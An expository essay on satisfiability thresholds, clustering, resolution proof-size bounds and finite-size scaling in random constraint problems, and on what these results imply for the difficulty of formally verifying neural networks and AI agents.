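# Hardness thresholds in random constraint problems and the limits of verifying AI behaviour

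## What is a hardness threshold, and what does it mean to verify a network or an agent?

A hardness threshold is a value of a measurable quantity at which a class of computational problems changes from easy to hard. The best-studied examples come from random constraint problems, in which a computer must choose values for many variables so that every condition on a randomly generated list holds. When the list is short, a solution almost always exists and a simple search finds it. As the list grows, it reaches a point where solutions abruptly disappear, and search programs take longest on problems near that point. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported this pattern for several famous problems in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991). They concluded that if the hard cases lie in a known region, one can predict whether a given problem is likely to be easy. They expected computer scientists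 to draw "phase diagrams" of whole problem domains to make such predictions.

Formal verification of an AI system means proving mathematically that it meets a precise specification of what it may do. Finding such a proof also involves solving a constraint problem, so verification might also have a phase diagram. If verification failed at a known point, we could predict which guarantees about AI are out of reach. If there is no such point, a verifier's failure on one network is weak evidence that it will fail on the next.

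Several research programmes depend on the answer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety-critical AI systems should carry a quantitative guarantee built from a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof. They argued that testing alone cannot supply this guarantee because testers can miss failures. They cited ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of release, despite months of evaluation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on the underlying mathematics. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann grants that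 a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposes instead a neural certificate, a learned mathematical object that is hard to find but takes little computation to check.

Proving properties of ordinary software has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such programs are divided into functions and loops, and a proof can follow that structure. A trained network is a very long arithmetic expression whose constants were set by training, and it has little such structure for a proof to follow.

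### Satisfiability and clause density

The standard constraint problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a given formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. When every clause has k literals, the problem is called k-SAT.

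Take three variables a, b and c, and two clauses:

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c)

Three variables allow eight assignments. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the second only when a and c are true and b is false. Each clause therefore rules out one assignment, so six remain and the formula is satisfiable. There are eight different clauses of this form, each ruling out a different assignment, so a formula containing all eight has no solution. Removing any one of them leaves exactly one solution.

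Clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. It is 2/3 for the two-clause formula and 8/3 for the one with all eight clauses. To study how density affects large formulas, researchers generate them at random. *Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'* (Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues, 1999) forms each clause by choosing k variables at random and negating each with probability one half. As density rises, the share of large random formulas that are satisfiable drops from nearly all to nearly none within a narrow band around the satisfiability threshold, which is about 4.27 for 3-SAT.

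SAT is one kind of constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), which asks for values for a set of variables that satisfy every constraint in a list. Another is graph colouring, where each node in a network gets one of K colours and nodes joined by a line must get different colours. School timetabling has this form, with lessons as nodes, hours as colours, and a line between any two lessons that share a teacher.

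### Worst cases and typical cases

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and checking it takes little time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs like this, which can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In coNP, the "no" answers have such proofs. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to coNP, since one satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. A correct "yes" is harder to prove. It requires a refutation, which is a proof that no assignment works, and going through all 2ᴺ assignments of N variables is not a short proof. Whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short refutation is the open question of whether NP equals coNP.

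For k of three or more, k-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and no such algorithm is known. But NP-completeness describes only the worst case, the slowest instance of each size, and nearly all instances could still be easy. Graph colouring, for example, is NP-complete, but Cheeseman and colleagues pointed out that earlier researchers had found it "almost always easy" on random graphs. Typical-case hardness is how long most instances from a stated distribution take to solve. It is undefined without that distribution, which is a problem for verifying networks because there is no agreed distribution over trained networks and the properties people want of them.

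On random 3-SAT, the typical search time rises and then falls as density grows. A search program soon finds a solution at low density, while at high density contradictions turn up early and cut the search short. In between, the program can set many variables before it hits a conflict and has to undo much of its work. Monasson and colleagues put the peak at the density where half the formulas are satisfiable.

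Some satisfiability thresholds are not hardness thresholds. Random 2-SAT also switches abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, at density 1, but an algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula in linear time. Cheeseman and colleagues had found no such boundary in their 2-SAT experiments, and took its absence as a clue to what makes a problem easy. Hard instances can also occur well away from a threshold. When the same researchers searched random graphs for a Hamilton circuit, a closed route through every node exactly once, the search still took time exponential in the graph's size on some graphs far from the boundary.

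### Specifications and violations

A specification for a neural network consists of a set C of inputs and a condition P on outputs. The network f meets the specification if P(f(x)) is true for every x in C. An input x in C for which P(f(x)) is false is called a violation, or counterexample.

The specification researchers study most is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for every input within a given distance of a chosen one. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), C contains every input that differs from a labelled example by at most ε in each coordinate, so each pixel of an image may shift by up to ε. P requires the correct label to score higher than every other label. Specifications can also cover more than the neighbourhood of a single input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural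 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Collins Aerospace for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. It requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

C usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers write down the constraints that a violation would satisfy: the input lies in C, each unit computes its output from its inputs, and the final output breaks P. Any solution to these constraints is a violation, and if there is none, the property holds. Bunel and colleagues stress that the verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one. The competition's file format follows the same convention, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

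The way the competition settles disputes reflects the difference between NP and coNP. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the alleged counterexample and accept it only if the output violates the property. They have no comparably quick way to check a claim that no violation exists. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives one of the reductions from 3-SAT that show this.

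The competition includes a set of problems built from random 3-SAT formulas. The set's designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable, a range that includes the 3-SAT threshold. The designer then converted each formula into a small network with one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only when the inputs encode a satisfying assignment, and a second indicates whether any input is not 0 or 1. Because the answers are known beforehand, the problems can be used to catch bugs in verifiers, which was their purpose.

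A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds a violation or proves that none exists. An incomplete verifier may stop with no verdict. The difference matters less under a time limit, which every competition problem has, because a complete verifier may also run out of time without reaching a verdict.

An agent acts repeatedly, and its actions change what it observes next, so a condition on single outputs is seldom enough. The condition "no action leads to a person being harmed", for example, refers to events outside the agent, so Dalrymple and colleagues also require a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to effects. Each input to be covered is then a whole course of events that the model allows, and a violation is one in which the agent's behaviour brings about a forbidden outcome. The guarantee may be a proof that covers every case or an upper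 bound on the probability of a violation. Either kind holds relative to the model, so if the model is wrong, even a flawless proof gives little assurance about the real agent.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is off when z is negative and on when z is positive, and in each state it is linear. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods find its maximum quickly. The difficulty lies in the number of combinations of states. Consider two units and one input:

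f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 3

The function is easy to follow on paper. It stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls to −1 at x = 3. Its maximum is 1. A verifier works from bounds because it starts without this picture.

Interval bounds take the least computation, because they track the range of each quantity separately. The first unit outputs between 0 and 3. The second outputs between 0 and 2, so its term contributes between −4 and 0. Adding the upper ends gives f ≤ 3, which is enough to prove the property "f is at most 3.1". The bound is loose because the two upper ends can't occur at the same x. The first unit reaches its maximum at x = 3, but the second is zero only when x is at most 1.

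Both units here are unstable neurons: as far as the bounds can tell, each may be on or off somewhere in the region. A relaxation replaces the exact problem with a looser and easier one whose answer is still a safe bound. Interval arithmetic is a crude relaxation. A better one traps each unstable unit between straight lines. The first unit lies on or below the line from 0 at x = −1 to 3 at x = 3, which is ¾(x + 1), and the second is never less than 0 or than x − 1. Hence

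f(x) ≤ ¾(x + 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1),

and the right-hand side peaks at x = 1 with the value 1.5. This settles "f is at most 1.6", though not "f is at most 1".

To prove that property, the verifier has to split the input range. Branch and bound is a search that bounds the worst output on a region and divides the region whenever the bound is inconclusive. Here it can divide the range at x = 1, where the second unit changes state. To the left, the second unit is off and f equals ReLU(x), which is at most 1. To the right, both units are on and f equals x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1, so the property holds on the whole range. Evaluating the network at x = 1 gives f = 1, which disproves the property "f is at most 0.9".

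Only the number in the property changed, while the network stayed the same. The effect is sharper for a verifier that uses only interval bounds and must split the input range until each piece passes. If the property is "f is at most 1 + m", the minimum number of pieces is log₂(1 + 2/m), rounded up.

| Property | Margin m | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 3.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| f ≤ 2 | 1 | 2 |
| f ≤ 1.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
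| f ≤ 1.01 | 0.01 | 8 |
| f ≤ 1 | 0 | no finite number is enough |

Finding a violation also gets harder as the bound approaches the true maximum from below. The property "f is at most 0.9" fails for every x between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 5% of the range, so a few dozen random guesses would probably find a violation. "f is at most 0.999" fails on only 0.05% of the range. The work therefore depends on how close the bound is to the true maximum, whether above or below it.

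If the verifier splits on the states of neurons instead of on the input, the search can be no deeper than the number of unstable neurons, because only linear problems remain once each of these is fixed as on or off. This limit helps little in a large network, since 50 unstable neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. How many of them the verifier must check depends on how soon its bounds become conclusive, which again depends on the margin.

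The margin of a real network is not known in advance, because computing it exactly means solving the verification problem. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) therefore predicted timeouts from quantities that take less computation, including the gap between the network's two highest scores, the first bounds the verifier obtains and the number of unstable neurons. By stopping runs they expected to time out, they cut total running time by 64% on average while certifying a comparable number of instances. Some of the difficulty is evidently predictable, although they also write that it is not known what makes certain instances harder than others.

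## What is known about the thresholds of random satisfiability problems?

A short calculation shows that random 3-SAT formulas are almost never satisfiable above a density of about 5.19. Take a random formula with n variables and m clauses, and fix any one assignment. A clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, and because the signs are random, this happens with probability 1/8. The assignment therefore satisfies one clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of solutions is

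2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn),

where α = m/n is the clause density. Once α exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.191, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the average number of solutions. So above 5.191 almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. Mathematicians call this the first-moment bound, "first moment" being another name for an average.

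The bound is too high because rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. At density 4.5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, yet nearly all such formulas have none. Formulas that have any solutions tend to have many, because each variable that no clause constrains doubles the number.

### The predicted value and the proofs

Physicists made a better estimate in the early 2000s by treating the variables like interacting particles in a disordered magnet. In their description, solutions near the threshold fall into clusters, groups of similar assignments that lie far from other groups. Adding clauses destroys clusters, and the threshold is the density at which the last ones vanish. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, recounts how this calculation put the 3-SAT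 threshold at about 4.267. The calculation used equations known as survey propagation, and it was an unproven heuristic.

Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, computed the predicted thresholds to many decimal places. The first-moment bound is 22% higher than the predicted value for 3-SAT and less than 0.1% higher for 10-SAT.

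| k | First-moment bound | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.191 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.740 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.832 | 21.117 |
| 7 | 88.376 | 87.785 |
| 10 | 709.436 | 708.915 |

Proving that a threshold exists took much longer than predicting where it lies. In 1999 Friedgut proved that the transition becomes sharp for every k. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, illustrates the theorem with two densities, one at which 90% of formulas are satisfiable and one at which 10% are. The gap between them shrinks to zero as n grows. But Friedgut's theorem doesn't rule out that both densities keep changing with n, so they might be near 4.2 for one value of n and near 4.3 for a much larger one. The satisfiability conjecture, which Chvátal and Reed formulated in 1992, states that both converge to a fixed density.

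*Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proves the conjecture for every k above an unspecified constant and shows that the threshold equals the physicists' value. Achlioptas and Vorobyev note that one half of the argument, as written, works only when k is at least 3,269. The 3-SAT case, which is the one people experiment with, stayed open for another decade.

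Gaia Carenini settled that case in 2026 by proving the conjecture for every k of three or more, and an internal OpenAI model found a second proof shortly afterwards. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) rewrites the model's proof for human readers. Gamarnik found the original short and readable on a technical level, but redundant, full of uncommon jargon and unclear about its key ideas.

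The proof adds random clauses to a formula one at a time and counts how many can be added before it becomes unsatisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable exactly when all k of its variables are frozen at the values that make its literals false. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)ᵏ. If half the variables of a 3-SAT formula were frozen, the probability would be 1/64, and the formula would stay satisfiable for only about 64 more clauses, however many variables it had. So a formula can't stay satisfiable for long with many frozen variables. The expected number of frozen variables, averaged over the number of clauses, is at most of order n^(1/k). It follows that removing a single clause seldom changes the count much, and that the count differs between formulas by at most about n^(1/2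 + 1/k) clauses, a vanishing share of n.

The proof must still show that the typical breaking density converges as n grows. It compares one large formula with two smaller, separate formulas at the same density. It turns the large formula into the pair step by step, each time replacing a clause that may span both groups of variables with a clause confined to one group. Because xᵏ is convex, the confined clause is at least as likely to eliminate the remaining solutions. The large formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as the two small ones are to both be satisfiable, so the typical breaking density can never fall far below a value it reached at a smaller size. Since it also can't exceed 2ᵏ, it converges.

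The 3-SAT threshold exists, but its exact value remains unproved. The upper bound had fallen from the first-moment bound of 5.191 to 4.4898 before Vorobyev lowered it to 4.268 in October 2026 with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. A month later Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the threshold is at most 4.26679, which is the physicists' prediction rounded up. The best lower bound is only 3.52, proved by showing that a particular algorithm finds solutions up to that density. Panchenko lists as an open problem whether the threshold equals the prediction for every k. Panchenko also proved that in large formulas at any fixed density above the threshold, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Finding a proof that one of these formulas has no solution may still be very hard.

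### Experiments on small formulas

The evidence that search is slowest near the threshold came from experiments, not from these theorems, which don't address running time. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor had found the pattern in graph colouring and Hamilton circuits. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque looked for it in random 3-SAT (*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, 1992). Their solver used the Davis–Putnam procedure, which sets one variable, then sets any others that are forced because a clause has only one literal left, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. They ran it on formulas of 20, 40 and 50 variables and counted its recursive calls. The count peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the density where half the formulas were satisfiable, and the peak rose steeply with the number of variables.

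They also explained why earlier researchers had found random satisfiability problems easy. Those researchers had included each literal in a clause with some fixed probability, so clause length varied, and such formulas are mostly easy at any density. The hard formulas appeared when every clause had exactly three literals.

In *Experimental Results on the Crossover Point in Random 3-SAT* (1996), Crawford and Auton measured the crossover, the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. They fitted the number of clauses there as 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3), where n is the number of variables. This gives a density of 4.34 clauses per variable at 50 variables and 4.29 at 100, so smaller formulas cross over at slightly higher densities. K-Dense's recent rerun, *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, roughly agrees, with crossovers at 4.37 for 50 variables and 4.27 for 100. It used a newly written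 solver of the Davis–Putnam family on 1,120 formulas at 16 densities between 3 and 6. With only about 35 formulas for each size and density, the second decimal means little, but formulas were again hardest to solve at the switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.

### Finite-size scaling

At 50 variables the drop from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable is a gentle slope. To infer what happens in very large formulas, Kirkpatrick and Selman borrowed a technique from physics in *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions* (1994). Suppose that the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν) for some number ν. Then curves for different sizes should coincide if one plots the share of satisfiable formulas against the rescaled density

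n^(1/ν) × (α − α*) / α*,

where α* is the threshold. One adjusts α* and ν until the curves overlap as well as possible. For 3-SAT the best fit was α* = 4.17 and ν = 1.5. At that rate, a tenfold increase in n would make the transition about 4.6 times narrower.

The fit was wrong about large formulas, even though the curves overlapped well. Its threshold estimate was about 0.1 below the value that physicists later predicted. Its estimate of the exponent ν was further off. Wilson proved in *On the Critical Exponents of Random k-SAT* (2002) that ν is at least 2. Some clauses in a random formula contain a variable that occurs nowhere else. Setting that variable can satisfy the clause without affecting any other, so these clauses have no effect on whether the formula is satisfiable. Their number varies by about √n from one formula to the next, so two formulas with the same nominal density differ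 by about √n in the number of clauses that matter. The transition can't be narrower than this variation. Formulas of up to about a hundred variables were too small to reveal this limit.

Upper bounds on the width were weak until recently. For over 25 years the best, from Friedgut and Bourgain, was of order n / log log n clauses, which grows almost as fast as n. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, improved it to n / log n, and then proved the conjecture with a bound that is a power of n. In Gamarnik's version of the OpenAI proof, the bound for 3-SAT is of order n^(5/6) clauses, or n^(−1/6) in density. The true exponent therefore lies between 1/6 and 1/2. For 2-SAT, whose transition Bollobás and colleagues described in detail, it is 1/3.

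Random k-SAT suggests four criteria for calling a slowdown in another problem a phase transition. First, the problem needs a control parameter, such as clause density, that can be read off an instance before solving it. Second, it needs a defined ensemble, meaning a rule for generating instances at each value of the parameter, because the same problem can look easy or hard under different rules. Third, the window in which the answer changes should narrow as instances grow. If the window stays equally wide at every size, the change is only a trend. Fourth, the computation needed to solve an instance should peak at the window, and the peak should grow with size. Checking the last two criteria requires at least two sizes, and even a good fit over several small sizes can extrapolate badly, as happened with estimates of ν.

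The first three marks concern only whether solutions exist. Only the fourth, which also concerns a solver, can fail when the others hold.

### Clusters, frozen variables and the overlap gap

The clusters in the physicists' calculation may explain why search slows down before solutions run out. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues traced how these clusters form as density increases in *Gibbs States and the Set of Solutions of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2007), again by heuristic methods. In 4-SAT at low density, nearly all solutions belong to one large connected set, and one can move between them by changing a few variables at a time. At a density of about 9.38, the clustering transition, this set splits into exponentially many clusters, each containing a negligible share of the solutions. At about 9.55, the condensation transition, a small number of clusters come to contain nearly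 all the remaining solutions. The last solutions disappear at about 9.93. In 3-SAT the first two transitions coincide at about 3.86, well below the satisfiability threshold of 4.267.

Condensation matters most for algorithms that estimate how likely each variable is to be true. These algorithms usually treat variables far apart in the formula as nearly independent. When a few clusters hold most of the solutions, this is no longer accurate, because the value of one variable indicates which cluster is likely and therefore gives information about distant variables.

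A variable can also be frozen within a cluster, meaning that it has the same value in every solution in that cluster but can have the other value in a different cluster. The frozen variables in Gamarnik's proof, by contrast, have the same value in every solution of the formula. A formula may have almost no variables frozen across all solutions even though every cluster has many frozen within it. If a search program sets a variable frozen within a cluster to the wrong value, it can't repair the mistake locally and may have to change many other variables at once or move to another cluster.

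The overlap gap property makes it possible to prove from this picture that certain algorithms fail. The overlap of two assignments is the fraction of variables on which they agree. In its simplest form, the property is that the overlap of any two solutions is either above or below a certain interval.

An algorithm is stable if its output changes only slightly when a single clause changes. Suppose a stable algorithm is run on a random formula, then rerun after each clause is replaced, until the whole formula is new. If it succeeded at every step, its output would move gradually from a solution of the first formula to a solution of the last. These two formulas are independent, so their solutions should agree on only about half the variables. The output's agreement with the first solution would therefore have to pass through the forbidden interval. If the gap also holds between solutions of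 the different formulas along the path, that is impossible, and the algorithm must fail at some step. This argument rules out stable algorithms of any speed but does not apply to unstable ones.

### Where solutions exist and where algorithms find them

For large k, solutions exist up to a density of about 2ᵏ ln 2, but known polynomial-time algorithms find them only at much lower densities. Vyas and Williams review these algorithms in *On Super Strong ETH*. Chao and Franco showed that the unit clause heuristic, which satisfies any clause with only one literal left and otherwise sets variables freely, finds solutions at densities up to a constant times 2ᵏ/k. Coja-Oghlan later improved this by a factor of order log k with an algorithm called Fix, which works up to about 2ᵏ (ln k)/k. Fix starts with every variable set to true and then repairs each failing clause, preferring to change a variable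 that no other clause relies on.

Ignoring lower-order terms, solutions persist up to k ln 2 / ln k times the density Fix can handle, which is about 3 times when k is 10 and about 15 times when k is 100. Between these two densities, almost every large formula has solutions, typically exponentially many, but no known polynomial-time algorithm has been proved to find one.

Bresler and Huang came close to showing that a large family of algorithms can do no better than Fix. In *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2022), they studied algorithms whose outputs are low-degree polynomials in the description of the formula, which include Fix and many message-passing methods. They proved that these algorithms all fail at about 4.91 times the density Fix reaches. The proof uses a stronger overlap gap that involves many solutions at once, because the version for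 pairs of solutions works only at higher densities.

*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) also mentions proofs that two kinds of decimation fail, a method that estimates each variable's probability of being true, fixes one variable and repeats. Such results motivate the conjecture that, for large k, polynomial-time search stops working at the clustering transition. The conjecture remains open because all the proved barriers apply to specific families of algorithms, and a polynomial-time algorithm outside them might still succeed.

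### Thresholds without hardness

The structure of 2-SAT explains why it has a sharp threshold but no hard region. A clause "a or b" amounts to two implications: if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. A formula with m clauses and n variables therefore has 2m implications among 2n literals, so each literal directly implies m/n others on average. When this density is below 1, chains of implications die out, but above 1 they spread through the formula until some variable's truth implies its falsehood and vice versa. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains such a contradiction, so an algorithm can decide satisfiability by following the chains, which is quick even at the threshold.

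XORSAT is a more troubling example because it is easy to solve despite having much of the structure that supposedly makes random k-SAT hard. Each constraint specifies whether the number of true variables among its k variables must be odd or even. For k = 3, random formulas switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a density of about 0.918. Their solutions break into well-separated clusters at about 0.818, and many variables are frozen within each cluster. A Davis–Putnam solver takes exponential time on these formulas, and the overlap gap obstructs stable algorithms. But every constraint is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find a solution, or show that none exists by deriving 0 = 1, in about n³ steps.

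XORSAT has all four marks when solved with Davis–Putnam, but only the first three when solved with Gaussian elimination. A sharp threshold or clustering can explain why a particular method performs poorly, but neither can establish that a problem is hard for every algorithm, because a method that exploits some other structure may be unaffected by them.

### How the hard region depends on the algorithm

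Even in 3-SAT, where nobody knows a shortcut like elimination, different solvers slow down at different densities. In *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability* (2005), Seitz, Alava and Orponen tested local search, which starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes variables in unsatisfied clauses. With well-chosen settings, the time to find a solution grew only linearly with the number of variables at densities above 4.2. These densities are far above the clustering transition at 3.86, so for small k clustering doesn't stop search in practice. However, local search can't show that a formula is unsatisfiable, so above the satisfiability threshold it runs forever.

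Linear programming lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1 and turns each clause into a linear inequality. It always finishes in polynomial time, but its answer is a true assignment only if the values are all whole numbers. As density rises, the method goes from usually succeeding to usually failing. Adding an artificial objective or extra inequalities called cutting planes changes the density at which this happens. In vertex cover, a related problem on networks, these transitions coincide with known changes in the structure of the random network. Researchers have tested many candidates for a matching structural change in random k-SAT and found none. Unlike the satisfiability threshold, the difficulty of a problem depends on the solver used.

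Well above the threshold, almost no formulas are satisfiable, but Vyas and Williams cite polynomial-time algorithms that solve the rare satisfiable ones once the density is at least about 4ᵏ/k. At that density, the many clauses give so much information about the solutions that search becomes easy again.

The hardest formulas may not be at the threshold. Researchers have long conjectured that random formulas are hardest there, and Vyas and Williams asked whether those formulas are as hard as the hardest anyone could construct. They analysed PPZ, an old algorithm named after its inventors, Paturi, Pudlák and Zane, which goes through the variables one at a time. If a clause can now be made true only by the current variable, PPZ sets the variable to do so, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Each forced variable saves a guess and so doubles the chance that a run ends in a solution.

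In the worst case the savings amount to a constant times n/k guesses, which gives a running time of

2^(n(1 − c/k))

for some constant c. On random formulas Vyas and Williams proved that PPZ saves more. Its running time is 2^(n(1 − c′ log k / k)) for another constant c′, at every density including the threshold. They first proved this for planted formulas, which one builds around a hidden solution, and then showed that success on planted formulas carries over to random satisfiable ones. Since PPZ is known to save no more than order n/k guesses on some specially built formulas, random formulas are provably easier for it than the worst ones.

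*Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (Lincoln and Yedidia, 2020) improved log k to (log k)² for formulas at the threshold. Its algorithm samples random assignments, counts how many clauses each satisfies, and searches only near those with unusually high counts, because an assignment close to a solution tends to satisfy more clauses than a random one. The test would be useless on a formula built so that these counts give little indication of where the solutions are, which is one way a worst case can be harder than a typical one.

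All these running times are still exponential in n for any fixed k. In principle they are no longer the best, because in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, with an algorithm that runs in subexponential time on every formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It therefore does not lower the peak that Mitchell and colleagues measured for formulas of any size a computer can store.

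## Why is proving that no violation exists harder than finding one?

A violation is a short proof that a network breaks its specification, but there may be no short proof that a network meets it. Verifying a safe system means refuting the constraints that a violation would satisfy, so the problem is on the unsatisfiable side of the threshold. Clusters, frozen variables and overlap gaps describe how solutions are arranged, so they are of little use where there are no solutions. The difficulty depends instead on how long a refutation has to be and how long it takes to find one.

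Refuting a formula means proving that it has no solution, so a guess that is usually right is not enough. A program that answered "unsatisfiable" to every large random 3-SAT formula of density 6 would almost always be right, but it would give the same answer to a formula built around a hidden solution, which is satisfiable. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, therefore require that a refutation algorithm never declare a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and that it refute at least half of the random formulas at a given density. It may reach no verdict on the rest. Incomplete verifiers for neural networks may similarly reach no verdict, but they must not certify a property that doesn't hold.

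### Resolution

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. It takes one clause containing a variable x and another containing its negation, and derives a clause containing everything else in both:

from (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), derive (A ∨ B).

The rule is sound because B must hold if x is true and A must hold if x is false. A resolution refutation is a sequence of such steps ending in the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Its size is the number of clauses it contains.

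Resolution can refute the formula made up of all eight three-literal clauses on a, b and c. Resolving (a ∨ b ∨ c) with (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) gives (a ∨ b). The other three pairs that differ only in c give (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b). Resolving these four on b gives a and ¬a, which resolve to the empty clause. The refutation has 15 clauses, including the eight from the formula.

Standard SAT solvers use resolution implicitly. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and colleagues describe how to turn a failed Davis–Putnam search into a resolution proof. Every branch of the search ends with some clause false. Where the solver tried both values of x, one clause failed with x true and another with x false. Resolving the two on x gives a clause that is already false before x has a value. Repeating this back to the start of the search produces the empty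 clause, the only clause that is false when no variable has a value. The proof is no larger than the search tree, so every Davis–Putnam solver is slow on a formula with no short resolution proof.

Modern solvers also learn a new clause from each conflict, which keeps them from repeating the same mistake. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, dominates practical SAT solving. It too is based on resolution, as *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long* (2014) explains, so the size of the shortest resolution proof limits its speed.

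### Why random formulas have no short resolution proofs

In *Many hard examples for resolution* (1988), Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that random formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs at any constant density above the threshold. Almost every large formula with n variables needs a resolution refutation of at least 2^(κn) clauses, where κ is a positive constant that depends on the density. The theorem is unconditional, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

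The reason is that small parts of a random formula contain no contradiction. Ten three-variable clauses picked at random from a formula with 10,000 variables usually contain 30 different variables. Boundary expansion is a stronger property because it covers every small set of clauses, not just typical ones. It requires that in any set of at most r clauses, the number of variables occurring in just one clause of the set is at least c times the number of clauses, for some fixed c > 0. Random formulas of constant density almost always have this property with r proportional to the number of variables.

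Any r clauses of such a formula can be satisfied together. One can pick a variable that occurs in only one of them, set it to satisfy that clause, remove the clause and repeat with the rest. A contradiction must therefore involve at least a fixed fraction of the variables and clauses.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson gave a simple way to show that expansion implies long proofs in *Short proofs are narrow* (2001). The width of a resolution proof is the number of literals in its longest clause. For each clause in the proof, count the fewest original clauses that together imply it. The count is 1 for an original clause and more than r for the empty clause, since any r original clauses can be satisfied together. A derived clause's count is at most the sum of the counts of the two clauses it came from, so two clauses with counts below r/2 can't produce one with a count above r. Some clause C in the proof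 must therefore have a count between r/2 and r.

This clause, C, has to be long. Let Q be a smallest set of original clauses that implies C, and suppose that some variable x occurs in only one clause D of Q and does not occur in C. Because Q is smallest, some assignment satisfies all of Q except D and makes C false. Changing the value of x makes D true and leaves C and the other clauses of Q unchanged. All of Q now holds while C is still false, which contradicts Q implying C. So C contains every variable that occurs in just one clause of Q, and by expansion there are at least cr/2 of these. The bound also holds for systems of linear equations, where *Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds for Random 3-CNFs via Deterministic Restrictions* (2024) uses it.

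Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed that if a 3-SAT formula with n variables has a refutation with S clauses, it also has one whose width, the length of its longest clause, is at most of order √(n log S). So if every refutation has width at least proportional to n, then log S must be at least proportional to n, and S is at least exponential in n.

### Proof size at higher densities

In Mitchell, Selman and Levesque's experiments, search time dropped quickly above the threshold, which suggested that hard formulas might occupy one narrow band. Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem did not rule this out for densities that grow with n. Sofronova and Sokolov recount in *A Lower Bound for k-DNF Resolution on Random CNF Formulas via Expansion* that the constant κ in the theorem's bound shrank so fast with density that the bound became trivial beyond about n(log n)^(1/4) clauses.

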